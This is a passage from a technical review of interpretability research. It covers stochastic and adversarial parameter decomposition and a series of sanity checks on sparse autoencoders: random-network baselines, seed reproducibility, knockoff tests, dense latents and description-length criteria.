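Braun and colleagues derive both priors from one description length. Suppose first that all C components have rank one, and that we record how much each contributes to the output on one input, using α bits per contribution. A full list takes Cα bits. If only n components contribute, we can list just those, using log C bits to name each one, for a total of n(log C + α) bits. With 1,000 components, 10 of them active and α = 8, the shorter list takes about 180 bits and the full list takes 8,000.

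If two rank-one components are nearly always active together, they can share a name. Describing the pair then takes log C + 2α bits, or 26, instead of 36. In general, an active component whose matrices have a total rank of r takes log C + αr bits, which gives the objective for an input x:

L(x) = Σ (log C + α·rank(P_c)), summed over the components active on x

Merging two components wastes bits whenever only one of them is active. If they are equally common, and a fraction q of the inputs that activate one also activate the other, merging shortens the description when

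α < (log C)/2 · q/(1 − q)

In the example, q has to exceed 62%. A larger α therefore gives a finer decomposition, and the researcher has to choose α. At α = 0 all the components merge into the original network, and as α grows without limit every component becomes rank one.

This objective leaves out the bits needed to send the components themselves, which a two-part code would include, and a separate loss makes the components add up to θ. The objective is therefore not a complete code for the weights or the outputs, so the regret bounds for description length do not apply to it.

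Gradient descent cannot directly minimise a rank or a count, so attribution-based parameter decomposition (APD), which Braun and colleagues built on this objective, uses substitutes. It estimates from gradients how much each component affects the output, keeps the k components with the largest effects, and trains them to reproduce the original output. It also penalises each component's singular values in place of its rank.

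The choice of k affected which errors APD made. One toy network handled 100 features that were each active 1% of the time, so an average of one feature was active per input. With k = 1.28 (an average over each batch), APD spread the computation for some features over several components. With k = 1, this happened less, but more components combined the computation for two features. SAEs mix features for the same reason when their L0 is too low.

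### Rank-one parts and random masks

Bushnaq, Braun and Sharkey (2025), in *Stochastic Parameter Decomposition*, removed the need to choose k. Their method (SPD) writes each weight matrix as a sum of rank-one parts:

W ≈ Σ u_c v_cᵀ

Part c reads the direction v_c and writes the direction u_c. The number of parts can exceed the rank of W, which allows for superposition. A higher-rank component appears as a group of parts that act together, and a separate clustering step has to find the group.

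For each input, small neural networks predict a causal importance g_c between 0 and 1 for every part. SPD then multiplies each part by a mask

m_c = g_c + (1 − g_c)r_c

where r_c is a random number between 0 and 1. A part with importance 1 always keeps its full strength, while a part with importance 0 can have any strength from zero to full. Training makes the masked network match the original's output, and a penalty on the importances pushes them down. A part can therefore have low importance only if weakening it at random, along with other unimportant parts, does little harm.

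Bushnaq and colleagues argue that in an ideal case, where there is no training noise and inactive mechanisms have no effect, any positive penalty is enough to make the intended decomposition the best one. The sparsity prior then only breaks ties between decompositions that reproduce the network equally well. A fixed k, by contrast, can force the method to leave out parts the network needs.

The two methods gave different results on the toy network with 100 features and 50 hidden neurons. APD split the output matrix into 100 components, roughly one per feature. SPD found 50 parts that were all active together, in effect a single component of rank 50. Bushnaq and colleagues attribute APD's result to a poor choice of k. They did not know the right answer for this matrix in advance, but SPD's decomposition matched the original neurons' contributions more closely.

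SPD failed in the same way when its importance penalty was too strong, but the failure was visible because the importances fell far below 1 and the output error rose. Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues later traced most of this failure to an implementation detail that let masks become negative (*Interpreting Language Model Parameters*, 2026).

The individual parts of the rank-50 component have no meaning of their own, because many other sets of 50 rank-one matrices add up to the same matrix. More generally, a penalty on how often parts are active cannot separate mechanisms that are always active together. A tendency that shaped everything a language model wrote would therefore be hard to isolate if other mechanisms in the same matrices were also always active.

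### A lookup table that passes the weak test

SPD requires that unimportant parts be removable in any combination. Bushnaq and colleagues show that the simpler test of removing them all at once and checking the output is too weak, by constructing a decomposition that passes it but explains nothing.

A decomposition can give each training input x its own component θ_x, which produces the right output on x and has importance 1 on x and 0 on every other input. One more component, equal to the weights θ minus all the other components, has importance 0 everywhere. The components add up to the weights, each input needs only one of them, and the output is perfect. But this decomposition is a lookup table of the training data, which anyone could build without looking inside the network.

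Suppose a network has a single weight of 1, so it computes y = x, and there are three training inputs. Each input's invented component can be 1, and the last component must then be −2 so that all four sum to the original weight. On the first input, that input's component alone gives the correct weight of 1, as do all four components together. But adding just one other input's component gives a weight of 2, and adding just the last component gives −1. Any test that leaves on some but not all of the unimportant components will therefore detect the table.

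Braun and colleagues had already required, for a similar reason, that unneeded components be removable in any combination, but APD relied on gradient estimates instead of testing these removals during training. This requirement also lets explanations be combined. If one set of components explains the output on x₁ and another explains the output on x₂, the two sets together should still give the right output on both.

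### Searching for the worst mask

Random masks check combinations only on average. With thousands of parts, a random draw is very unlikely to hit the most harmful combination. Bushnaq and colleagues found that after training with random masks alone, a deliberate search could find masks that made the output worse than random. Their new method, adversarial parameter decomposition (VPD), includes this search in training:

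1. It writes each weight matrix as a sum of rank-one parts plus a remainder, Δ = W − Σ u_c v_cᵀ, so the total is always exact. The remainder can have any rank. It always has importance 0, and a penalty keeps it small.
2. A transformer reads the original network's activations from every layer and predicts the importance of each part at each position in the text.
3. The importances set the range of allowed masks, as in SPD. The remainder also gets a mask.
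4. VPD draws some masks at random. It finds others by gradient ascent, adjusting the numbers r_c in small steps to increase the KL divergence between the masked network's predictions and the original's.
5. Training updates the parts and the importance predictor to reduce the divergence under both kinds of mask. It also penalises high importances and, through a separate term, parts that are important too often.

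### Results on a 67-million-parameter model

Bushnaq and colleagues applied VPD to a four-layer language model with 67 million parameters, about 28 million of which are in the 24 matrices they decomposed. They started with 38,912 parts. After training, 9,972 were still live, meaning their average importance was above one millionth. On average, 205 parts were active at each position in the text, or 2.1% of the live ones.

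The model's own prediction loss was 2.71. Without the remainder, the decomposed versions did slightly to moderately worse:

| Parts kept | Loss | Equivalent share of original training |
|---|---|---|
| Original model | 2.71 | 100% |
| All parts at full strength | 2.72 | 82% |
| Unimportant parts weakened at random | 2.84 | 27% |
| Only parts with importance above 0 | 2.94 | 12% |
| Only parts with importance above 0.5 | 3.02 | 8% |

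The last column gives the point in the original training run at which the model had the same loss. Keeping only the important parts raises the loss by only 0.2 to 0.3, but by that measure it removes most of what the model learned in training.

Guessing the wrong number of parts did little harm. VPD ended up with 6,500 to 7,000 live parts, by a slightly different count, when it had anywhere from half to four times as many available. In the same comparison on transcoders, which resemble SAEs but predict a layer's output from its input, the number of live latents grew roughly in proportion to the dictionary size.

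VPD also lost less performance than transcoders at the same sparsity when each method used its standard training loss, but not when the transcoders, like VPD, were trained on the model's final output. When each transcoder received the original model's activations, as in training, replacing all the layers raised the loss by as little as 0.18, compared with 0.32 to 0.42 for VPD. When each one received activations that earlier transcoders had already altered, the loss rose by about 2.9 to 3.5, while VPD's increase stayed in the same range. The transcoders' low error on the original activations was therefore poor evidence that they had captured what each layer does.

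### Under worst-case masks

VPD did much worse when Bushnaq and colleagues searched longer for harmful masks:

| Search steps | KL divergence from the original model |
|---|---|
| 20 | 0.83 |
| 40 | 1.35 |
| 80 | 3.84 |
| 160 | 25.3 |
| 320 | 40.2 |

If these figures are in nats, as is usual, a model that gave all 50,277 tokens equal probability would score at most 10.8. After 160 steps the masked model is therefore much further from the original than uniform guessing would be, even though the masks fully preserve every part with importance 1. The harm can be measured, but it jumps between 80 and 160 steps and nothing in the method limits it, so the failure isn't graceful.

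Worst-case masks also change which parts seem to matter for a single prediction. Given the text "< u , v", the model predicts a closing angle bracket with probability 0.547. Bushnaq and colleagues looked for a small set of parts that would preserve this prediction. When they tested each set by turning off all the other parts at once, they found a circuit of 14 parts that predicted the bracket correctly. That circuit failed completely under worst-case masks. When they included worst-case masks in the search from the start, the resulting circuit had 158 parts.

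An experiment on the larger circuit suggests that the stricter test is more accurate. Removing the circuit's attention output parts in layer 1 from the original model cut the bracket's probability from 0.547 to 0.015. When the researchers removed the same parts from the circuit and turned off everything outside it, the probability stayed near 1, as if those parts did not matter. When they used worst-case masks instead, it fell to 0.021, close to the original model's 0.015.

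On "The princess lost her crown", a circuit of six parts gave "her" a probability of 0.895, compared with 0.586 in the original model. The probability was probably higher because the circuit left out parts that favour other words. Under worst-case masks, it fell below 0.0005. A circuit of 150 parts, found with worst-case masks, was also incomplete, as its probability for "her" fell to 0.443. Bushnaq and colleagues suspect that much published research on circuits has the same flaw, because it tests circuits without searching for harmful combinations.

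### When separate circuits merge

A rank-one matrix looks like the simplest possible part, but it can contain several mechanisms. Suppose one circuit reads direction v₁, another reads v₂, and both write to the same neurons along u. Their sum is

uv₁ᵀ + uv₂ᵀ = u(v₁ + v₂)ᵀ

which also has rank one. If the circuits are never active together, the merged part is important exactly when one of the two separate parts would be. The total importance is therefore the same, and so are the output and the sum of the weights.

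Bushnaq and colleagues point to a theoretical network that packs 64 circuits into layers 21 neurons wide. Only one circuit is active at a time, and the circuits form groups of eight that share all their input neurons or all their output neurons. VPD's importance penalty does not favor 64 parts over eight. Bushnaq and colleagues also saw signs of merging in real decompositions, where some parts seemed to do two unrelated jobs, depending on whether the activation pointed along v or against it.

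The model is not wrong here, because VPD can represent the separate circuits. But the rank limit and the importance penalty do not favour them over the merged version, and neither the reconstruction losses nor more data will settle the matter. The frequency penalty breaks the tie. Let s_c be the total importance of part c over a batch, with each importance raised to a power that falls from 2 to 0.4 during training. The penalty is proportional to

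Σ s_c log(1 + s_c)

If eight circuits are each fully important at 100 positions, this sum is 5,327 when they are separate parts and 7,717 when they are merged into one part, although the total importance is 800 in both cases.

Bushnaq and colleagues justify the logarithm by arguing that rounding errors in a frequently used part affect more inputs, so its weights need more bits of precision, and the number of extra bits grows with the logarithm of its frequency. However, they say they chose the formula largely by trial and error.

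The frequency penalty could split a general mechanism into specialised copies for different contexts. The masks discourage this, because copies that are unimportant on an input may still be on, and their combined output would then be too large. The result depends on the balance between these losses, which the researcher sets by hand. If the frequency penalty is too weak, VPD tends to find fewer parts, each doing several jobs.

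### How much robustness to demand

Bushnaq and colleagues agree that the decomposition should be more robust to worst-case masks, but they argue that requiring complete robustness would rule out good explanations. In theories of superposition, circuits that the network isn't using still add a little noise, which mostly cancels. If 10,000 unused circuits each add 0.001 or −0.001 at random, the total is typically about 0.1 in size. A mask that removes all the negative contributions leaves a total of about 5. A decomposition that could withstand such a mask would have to count thousands of unused circuits as important, so its description of the network would no longer be short.

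To stop the search from exploiting this noise, their evaluation applies the same values of r_c to all 128 texts in a batch, so a mask does well only if it harms the model's output on many texts. This makes it harder to dismiss the huge divergences after 160 steps as noise. Bushnaq and colleagues expect that better training could make VPD substantially more robust.

They have no firm answer to how much robustness is enough, but they suggest requiring it for the ablations that researchers are likely to perform in practice. That is sensible for someone who wants to edit a model and can test the edit, but less reassuring for someone searching a model for unknown behaviour, who cannot know in advance which combinations will matter.

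They also acknowledge that VPD minimises a proxy. It shortens the description of the weights used on each input, whereas a researcher wants a short description of the computation, including how the parts interact through the network's nonlinear steps. Merged circuits are one case where shortening the first doesn't shorten the second, and there may be others. Nobody has a general measure of how simple a part's computation is, so the frequency penalty fixes this one known problem but not any that are still unknown.

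### Testing the parts by editing them

*Targeted Recovery of Weight-Space Mechanisms From Neural Networks* (Vigouroux and Sharkey, 2026) extends the approach to decompose only the mechanisms that a network uses on chosen inputs. The paper provides new tests, but it is not an outside replication, since Sharkey co-wrote the papers on all three earlier methods.

On the same 67-million-parameter model, they targeted CSS, the language for styling web pages. Finding 1,638 parts took about 7% of the computation used for the full decomposition, and the divergence under worst-case masks was 0.45. A model made only of these parts stayed fairly close to the original on CSS, with a divergence of about 0.6, but its divergence was at least 2 on every other language they tried.

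Their method also trains on ordinary text, with the remainder Δ switched fully on. When Vigouroux and Sharkey left this text out and trained only on the prompts "import numpy as" and "import pandas as", the parts reproduced the right completions, "np" and "pd", but removing any part badly disrupted the model on other text. The activations on two prompts span only a few directions in activation space, so training on them alone leaves the parts arbitrary in all the others.

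With the full method, they found 248 parts for these prompts in a larger, 12-layer model. They then took two pairs of parts, each with one part specific to "numpy" and one to "pandas", and swapped the output directions within each pair. The edited model completed "import numpy as" with "pd" and "import pandas as" with "np", and its predictions barely changed on most other text. Training had not optimised for such swaps, so this result is better evidence that the parts match something real in the network than low reconstruction error is. But the test covered only two short memorised phrases, which are unusually easy to edit.

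Redundancy remains a problem for both the full and the targeted methods. If a network has two mechanisms that can each do the same job alone, the importance penalty favours counting only one of them as important. Every allowed mask then leaves that one on, so even a perfect search for the worst mask would not reveal that the decomposition has missed the other.

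## Tests on real models: random baselines, repeated runs and leftover error

Vigouroux and Sharkey could test their parts by editing the model, because they knew in advance what a successful swap of "np" and "pd" would look like. For most latents in an SAE, nobody knows the right answer, so researchers rely on indirect tests, such as running the same method on a network that has learned nothing, or training the SAE twice and comparing the results.

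### SAEs trained on random networks

If an SAE finds interpretable latents in an untrained network, interpretable latents are not enough to show what a trained network has learned. Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) tested for this in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, using Pythia language models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters. They replaced the trained weights with Gaussian noise of the same mean and variance, either including the word embeddings or leaving them as trained, and then trained TopK SAEs on the activations. As a control, they kept the trained weights but replaced each token's embedding with fresh noise every time the token appeared.

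They scored 100 latents from each SAE automatically. A language model wrote an explanation of each latent from text that activated it, then used the explanation to judge whether new examples had the right tokens marked. In the largest model, the scores for trained and random networks overlapped, while the control scored near chance. The gap between trained and random networks was wider in small models.

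The latents did differ between trained and random networks. Heap and colleagues used entropy to measure how widely each latent's activation spread over different tokens. Entropy is 0 bits for a latent that fires on a single token and 3 bits for one that fires equally on eight. It rose in later layers of trained networks but stayed low in random networks, where one latent, for instance, fired on the word "small".

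Such a latent may be a correct description of the random network. If the token embeddings are sparse combinations x = Dz, a random matrix W turns them into Wx = (WD)z, which has the same sparse coefficients in new directions. Heap and colleagues raise this possibility, and in toy experiments they also found that random networks make even Gaussian inputs look sparser. The sparsity assumption could therefore be true of a random network. Their experiment shows only that a high explanation score is not evidence of learned computation.

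### SAEs with random parts

A second kind of baseline keeps the trained network but restricts learning in part of the SAE. In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) froze either the encoder or the decoder at random values. A third version used a "soft-frozen" decoder, whose directions could move during training but had to keep a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with their random starting points. They trained all three versions on 500 million tokens and compared them with ordinary SAEs.

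For BatchTopK SAEs with 73,728 latents and an L0 of 160, on a middle layer of Gemma-2-2B, the averages over three seeds were:

| SAE | Explained variance | Probing accuracy, one latent | Causal editing score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fully trained | 0.85 | 0.72 | 0.72 |
| Soft-frozen decoder | 0.79 | 0.66 | 0.73 |
| Frozen decoder | 0.57 | 0.69 | 0.55 |
| Frozen encoder | 0.48 | 0.64 | 0.64 |

Guessing would give a probing accuracy of 0.5. The editing test measures whether one fact about a subject, such as the country Paris is in, can be changed without changing others, such as the language people speak there. In a separate test of automatic explanations, the soft-frozen SAE scored 0.88 and the fully trained one 0.90.

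No single baseline does well on every metric, so Korznikov and colleagues' conclusion that the baselines match trained SAEs is too strong. The soft-frozen decoder comes closest on reconstruction and editing, and the frozen decoder comes closest on probing. Across two models and three layers, the fully trained SAE had significantly higher explained variance in all 30 comparisons, better probing accuracy in 21 and better editing scores in 20.

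The soft-frozen decoder can also learn a great deal despite its random start. A direction with a cosine similarity of 0.8 to its starting point can still have a similarity of 0.6 to a feature perpendicular to that starting point, whereas two random directions in this 2,304-dimensional space typically have a similarity of about 0.02. But when Korznikov and colleagues required a similarity of at least 0.95 to the starting point, which caps the similarity to such a feature at about 0.3, the probing accuracy was still 0.64 and the editing score 0.68.

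Freezing the decoder is also a weak test of probing and explanation scores, because both depend only on when latents fire, which the encoder determines. Freezing the encoder is a stronger test, but about 30% of the latents still had explanation scores above 0.7. With tens of thousands of random directions to choose from, some will correlate with almost any concept.

The editing score has a different weakness. It averages success at changing the target fact with success at leaving others alone, so an edit that does nothing would score about 0.5. Fully trained SAEs scored only 0.51 to 0.53 in the later Gemma layer and in Llama-3-8B, so a baseline can match them there while barely improving on no edit.

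### Feature recovery next to explained variance

Korznikov and colleagues also trained SAEs on synthetic activations made from 3,200 random directions in 100 dimensions, with an average of 20 active at once. They gave the SAEs the correct number of latents and the correct L0. When all features were equally common, a BatchTopK SAE explained about 67% of the variance but recovered only three of the 3,200 directions at a cosine similarity threshold of 0.8. A TopK SAE recovered 99.9% of the directions.

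In a more realistic version, some features were thousands of times as common as others. The first two columns of results below come from that version. The last two come from SynthSAEBench, the benchmark with 16,384 known features, where recovery is the average similarity between each true feature and its closest latent:

| SAE | Explained variance | Features recovered | SynthSAEBench: explained variance | SynthSAEBench: average similarity |
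|---|---|---|---|---|
| TopK | 0.71 | 43% | 0.95 | 0.83 |
| BatchTopK | 0.71 | 7–9% | 0.89 | 0.49 |
| JumpReLU | 0.71 | 7–9% | 0.89 | 0.50 |
| Matryoshka | 0.71 | 7–9% | 0.84 | 0.38 |

At equal explained variance, the share of features recovered differed by a factor of about five. Nearly all the features the SAEs recovered were among the most common.

These numbers probably exaggerate the problem for real SAEs. The synthetic data have one active feature for every five dimensions, while an SAE with an L0 of 160 on Gemma-2-2B implies one for every 14, which would mean less interference. The ranking of SAE types is also uncertain. Matryoshka SAEs came last here but first in Chanin and Garriga-Alonso's SynthSAEBench tests, which used different training settings. On real activations, TopK SAEs had no special advantage over their frozen versions.

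### The same data with a different seed

Retraining an SAE from different random starting weights shows how much its latents depend on chance. Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, trained pairs of TopK SAEs on the same activations in the same order. They then paired each latent in one SAE with a latent in the other to maximise the average similarity, once using encoder directions and once using decoder directions. They counted a latent as shared if both pairings gave it the same partner and both similarities were at least 0.7.

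In Pythia-160M, 42% of the 32,768 latents were shared, compared with 30% of the 131,072 latents in Llama 3 8B. Adding latents or allowing more of them to be active reduced the overlap, and longer training increased it.

Some unmatched latents were easy to interpret. One fired on abbreviated country names in citations of US Supreme Court cases, and its explanation scored 0.87, but its similarity to the latent paired with it in the other SAE was only 0.10. A latent with a convincing explanation therefore may not appear in a second run.

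The runs could disagree even if their latents were correct, because the network might have more features than the SAE has latents, and each run could find a different subset of those features. With nine SAEs, Paulo and Belrose found that about 35% of latents appeared in just one. If every feature were equally likely to be found, a latent with a 58% chance of being absent from one other run would be absent from all eight others only about 1% of the time. Random selection could explain the 35% only if many features had a very low chance of being found.

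Korznikov and colleagues found that after 5% of training, one of their SAEs already explained 80% of the variance, compared with 86% at the end, while most of its decoder directions were still close to their random starting points. This may contribute to the disagreement, because an SAE that can reconstruct well without moving its directions far is likely to end up with directions that still depend on where they started.

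SAEs also need far less data to reconstruct well than to learn reproducible latents. *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders* (Ghosh, Mathai and colleagues, 2026) compared SAEs trained on 5 to 50 million tokens with versions trained on 500 million. Even at 5 million tokens, reconstruction was close to the 500-million-token level. But by the same strict definition of a shared latent, a BatchTopK SAE on Gemma-2-2B shared only 2% of its latents with the 500-million-token version when trained on 5 million tokens, and 29% when trained on 50 million.

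Even these figures may be too high, because two of the three matched pairs that Ghosh and colleagues give as examples have the same position in both dictionaries, which suggests that the SAEs started from the same weights. Ghosh and colleagues also prove that SAEs trained on different amounts of data eventually learn the same latents, but the proof assumes that only one dictionary minimises the loss, apart from reorderings of it. Where that assumption fails, we cannot expect more data to produce agreement.

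### Are unstable latents useless?

In *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026) looked at individual latents across 96 TopK SAEs trained on GPT-2. About 52% of latents reappeared in at least 95% of the other runs, and about 10% reappeared in at most 5%. The unstable latents fired less often and were more likely to respond to fragments of words or punctuation. Removing them affected reconstruction and next-word prediction much less than removing stable latents did, even when the researchers removed four times as many unstable ones.

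Unstable latents may still describe something real. In a synthetic test, Gerasimov and colleagues placed 80 features in general directions and 20 in a single plane. SAEs found the first group in nearly every run. Latents for the second group reappeared only about a quarter of the time, although the SAEs found roughly the right plane. This resembles the rotated Gaussian, where the data determine the space but not the axes within it.

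The evidence for GPT-2 is more mixed. The unstable latents in one run span a similar subspace to those in another, but that subspace takes up about 60% of the dimensions, and any two subspaces that large overlap considerably. The stronger evidence is that a classifier trained to recognise unstable directions in one run worked almost as well on another. Such latents may be good enough for describing a region of activation space, but using them to name or edit a single latent is riskier.

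More training helped only up to a point, and about 8% of latents were still unstable after ten billion tokens. The type of SAE mattered more. At an explained variance of 0.86, a ReLU SAE with an L1 penalty had 0.6% unstable latents, compared with 5.3% for a TopK SAE, but the ReLU SAE used 91 active latents per input and the TopK SAE used 32.

Stability also distinguished trained networks from random ones, which explanation scores did not. When Gerasimov and colleagues trained SAEs on a randomly initialised GPT-2, the share of stable latents fell sharply, although many latents still had good explanations. This makes it less likely that SAEs on random networks are recovering a fixed set of sparse features. It is still possible, because GPT-2's vocabulary has about 50,000 tokens and the SAEs had only 16,384 latents, so different runs could have recovered different tokens.

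### When agreement is not enough

Agreement between runs is easier to achieve with a small dictionary. *Base Models Know How to Reason, Thinking Models Learn When* (2025) reports that SAEs with only 15 latents, trained on sentence-level activations from a reasoning model, matched 93% of their latents across five seeds. But small dictionaries are also the most prone to hedging, and agreement across seeds doesn't rule it out because every run could hedge in the same way.

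Principal component analysis (PCA), which finds the perpendicular directions of greatest variance, shows the same limitation more clearly. It has no random starting weights, so it gives the same answer every time it runs on the same data, but its directions can change when the data change. In a further test, Peng and colleagues compared how much changing the data affected PCA and their SAEs. They trained SAEs with 16,384 latents on different collections of text, including one built from Wikipedia and one that excluded it. Between 26% and 59% of the SAE directions matched across collections, compared with at most 15%, and usually about 1%, of the PCA directions.

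This is some of the best evidence in favour of SAEs, because a direction that depended only on the mix of topics in the training text should not reappear when the text changes. Directions that common features share were also more likely to match. However, PCA is a weak baseline because it cannot represent more directions than the space has dimensions. Korznikov and colleagues' frozen SAEs would be a stronger baseline.

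### Knockoffs and false discoveries

A search through 32,000 latents for one that tracks sentiment will find some that appear to do so by chance. *Which Sparse Autoencoder Features Are Real?* (Enkhbayar, 2025) addresses this with knockoffs, a statistical method that gives every candidate variable a synthetic copy. The copies have the same correlations with one another and with the other variables as the originals do, but carry no information about the label beyond what the originals provide.

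A logistic regression with an L1 penalty then predicts the label from the latents and their copies together. For latent j, let βⱼ be its coefficient and β̃ⱼ the coefficient of its copy, and define

Wⱼ = |βⱼ| − |β̃ⱼ|

If the latent adds nothing to what the other latents reveal about the label, Wⱼ is as likely to be negative as positive. The number of latents with W below −t therefore estimates how many useless ones have W above t by luck. The method picks the smallest threshold t for which

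(1 + number with W ≤ −t) / (number with W ≥ t) ≤ q

and selects the latents with W of at least t. On average, at most a share q of the selected latents should be false discoveries.

Enkhbayar applied this to the 512 most active latents of an SAE for Pythia-70M, using 4,096 labelled film-review sentences and q = 0.1. The method selected 129 latents, so at most 11 can have had negative values at least as large in size as the threshold. If the assumptions hold, at most 10% of selections should be false on average over repeated experiments, or about 13 of these 129, but any single experiment could exceed that.

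The guarantee's main assumption, that the copies have the right distribution, is doubtful here because Enkhbayar generated them as if the latents were Gaussian. A latent that is exactly zero on most inputs is far from Gaussian, so its copy may be easy to tell apart from the original. The test also doesn't show that the other 383 latents are noise, because it could have missed a weak effect or rejected a latent because another one carries the same information.

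Even a perfect knockoff test would check only the link between a latent and a label. A latent that mixes a sentiment feature with something else would still predict sentiment, so it could pass.

### Latents that are nearly always on

Seven of Enkhbayar's ten highest-ranked latents fired on more than half of the inputs. Such dense latents are common in SAEs, even though the sparsity penalty or limit is meant to prevent them. They could be an accident of training or a sign that part of the activation is not sparse.

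Xiaoqing Sun and colleagues argued for the second explanation in 2025. They found that many dense latents come in pairs that point in opposite directions. An SAE would need such a pair to represent a quantity v that can be positive or negative along a direction d, because a single latent's activation can't be negative. One latent contributes max(v, 0) along d and the other max(−v, 0) along −d, so one of the two is nearly always on.

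Sun and colleagues then removed the subspace spanned by the dense latents from the activations and trained a new SAE. Far fewer dense latents appeared, which suggests that dense latents come from the activations and not from the training procedure. They also linked some dense latents to specific functions, such as tracking position in the text or regulating how uncertain the model's next-word prediction is.

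The sparsity assumption is therefore false for at least part of what these networks represent. The experiment is better evidence for the dense subspace than for the individual latents in it, because other axes might describe the same subspace just as well.

### What the reconstruction leaves out

If an SAE has captured all the structure in the activations, the error x − x̂ should look like noise. Joshua Engels and colleagues tested this in 2024 by trying to predict the error from the original activation with a linear map. They predicted about half the variation in the error vector and more than 90% of the variation in its squared length. Larger and smaller SAEs also tended to do badly on the same text.

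An SAE's error can be predictable even when its dictionary is missing no features. An L1 penalty makes latents too small, and if it shrank every reconstruction of x to 0.9x, a correct dictionary would still leave a perfectly predictable error of 0.1x. But shrinkage is unlikely to be the whole explanation. Wes Gurnee reported in 2024 that replacing GPT-2's activations with SAE reconstructions changed its predictions 2 to 4.5 times as much as random errors of the same length did, and that correcting for shrinkage did not remove the effect. SAE errors therefore fall disproportionately in directions that affect the network's predictions. Random errors are a weak baseline because a network may ignore most random directions, but the result still shows that error size alone understates how much SAE errors change predictions.

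### Probing against simple baselines

A practical way to assess a prior is to test whether it helps with a task, such as detecting a concept from a few labelled examples. A linear probe on Gemma-2-2B has to learn 2,304 weights. If one of an SAE's 65,536 latents tracks the concept, specifying that latent takes only 16 bits, so the SAE should have an advantage when labels are scarce. This luckiness argument fails if the concepts people care about do not match individual latents.

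Subhash Kantamneni and colleagues tested sparse autoencoder (SAE) probes in 2025 on 113 classification data sets. They concentrated on conditions where a good prior should help, including few examples, unbalanced classes, wrong labels and a shift between training and test data. SAE probes did best on some data sets. But adding them to the ordinary methods gave no consistent improvement when the researchers used validation data to choose the best method for each data set.

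Google DeepMind's interpretability team reached a similar conclusion in March 2025, when it tried to detect harmful intent in users' requests. Linear probes on the activations worked almost perfectly, even on kinds of data absent from training. Probes that used a few SAE latents generalised worse. So did linear probes trained on the SAE's reconstructions, which suggests that the reconstructions had lost relevant information. The team then gave SAE research a lower priority.

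One reply is that these tests evaluate SAEs on the wrong task. Kenny Peng and colleagues argued in 2025 that SAEs are poorly suited to acting on concepts that people can already label, but useful for discovering concepts nobody thought to look for. A linear probe cannot discover such concepts because it needs labels. The argument is reasonable, but it means that probing results provide little evidence about discovery, the use its proponents care about most. False positives are also more serious in discovery, since there are no labels to check them against.

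The 2026 tests by Peng and colleagues give some support to larger SAEs. For word prefixes, cities and biological species, they chose the latent that best detected each category on one set of examples and scored it on another. Average scores were highest with 65,536 or 131,072 latents, for both broad and narrow categories. They did not compare these scores with those of linear probes, so the result shows that SAEs improve with size but doesn't show whether they beat simpler methods.

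### Which false assumption each test can detect

These tests disagree less than they appear to, because they check different assumptions:

| Assumption | Test that can show it is false | What can escape the test |
|---|---|---|
| An interpretable latent reflects learned computation | SAE on a random network | Learned latents that respond to single tokens |
| A high score requires learned directions | SAE with frozen parts | Errors that full training introduces |
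| The data determine one dictionary | New seeds or new training text | A mistake that every run repeats |
| The latent adds information about a label | Knockoffs | A latent that mixes features |
| Everything in the activation is sparse | Dense latents and structured error | Dense structure that many sparse latents imitate |
| A few latents preserve what a task needs | Comparison with linear probes | Concepts without labels |

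The mixing caused by too low an L0 is hard to detect with any of these tests except, to some extent, probing. Training favors mixing in every run, so the mixed latents can match across seeds and still be easy to explain. The tests can miss absorption in the same way, because every run uses the same penalty.

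## Setting sparsity from the data and keeping a dense remainder

Because tests often miss the effects of a badly chosen sparsity level, several groups have tried to avoid fixing one in advance. Some set the number of active latents from the data. Others add a dense part alongside the sparse code, so the latents don't have to account for the whole activation.

### Choosing an SAE by its description length

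Ayonrinde, Pearce and Sharkey (2024), in *Interpretability as Compression*, choose between SAEs by counting the bits needed to send activations to a receiver who accepts any reconstruction error below a tolerance ε. The sender transmits the decoder once, then the active latents for each activation. The MDL-SAE is the SAE with the shortest message among those that meet the tolerance.

With N latents and B bits for each active latent's value, one activation takes at most about

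L0 × (B + log₂ N) bits

because the sender also has to name each active latent. For a GPT-2 SAE with 25,000 latents, an L0 of 65 and 7 bits per value, this is 1,405 bits. Sending the 768 entries of the activation directly at the same precision takes 5,376 bits, though that would lose almost nothing, while the SAE explains only 93% of the variance. Naming the active latents as a set, as in the code that sends the count first, would save the SAE another 300 bits or so.

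The formula leaves out the decoder because its size does not grow with the data. That is a mistake for very sparse SAEs. For example, an SAE could have a separate latent for each of a million activations and an L0 of 1. The formula gives only 27 bits per activation, but the decoder needs another 5,376 bits for each activation it stores. Ayonrinde and colleagues exclude such lookup tables with a different calculation, which counts every possible 128-token sequence and gives 13,993 bits. That figure seems to come from multiplying B by log₂ N instead of adding them, which would give about 2,006. Measuring the error on new activations, as they recommend for small data sets, is a better safeguard because a lookup table would exceed the error tolerance.

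### Why the shortest description may not be the sparsest

Suppose that features A and B are each active on 20% of inputs, always with the value 1. An SAE can use one latent for each feature, or three latents for "A alone", "B alone" and "both". Ayonrinde and colleagues compare these options by adding up the entropy of each latent, the average number of bits needed to say whether it is on:

| Latents | Both active on 4% of inputs | Both active on 15% of inputs |
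|---|---|---|
| A, B | L0 0.40, 1.44 bits | L0 0.40, 1.44 bits |
| A alone, B alone, both | L0 0.36, 1.51 bits | L0 0.25, 1.18 bits |

The three-latent dictionary always has the lower L0. Minimising description length selects the two true features when they are independent, but selects the three-latent dictionary once the features occur together on about 9% of inputs, a correlation of about 0.3. It therefore reduces unnecessary splitting but does not guarantee the right features.

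Even this limited preference depends on encoding each latent separately, which Ayonrinde and colleagues require so that people can interpret latents one at a time. The latents in either dictionary identify exactly which of the four cases occurred, so a code that used the dependence between latents would need the same number of bits for both.

A code designed for a hierarchy can discourage absorption. Suppose 40% of inputs mention an animal and half of those mention a bird. Separate latents for "bird" and "other animal" have an L0 of 0.4 and take 1.44 bits per input when coded independently. If the "animal" latent fires for birds too, L0 rises to 0.6, but the code takes only 1.37 bits if it includes the state of the "bird" latent only when "animal" is on. Coding these two latents independently would take 1.69 bits.

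### The MNIST experiment and an objection

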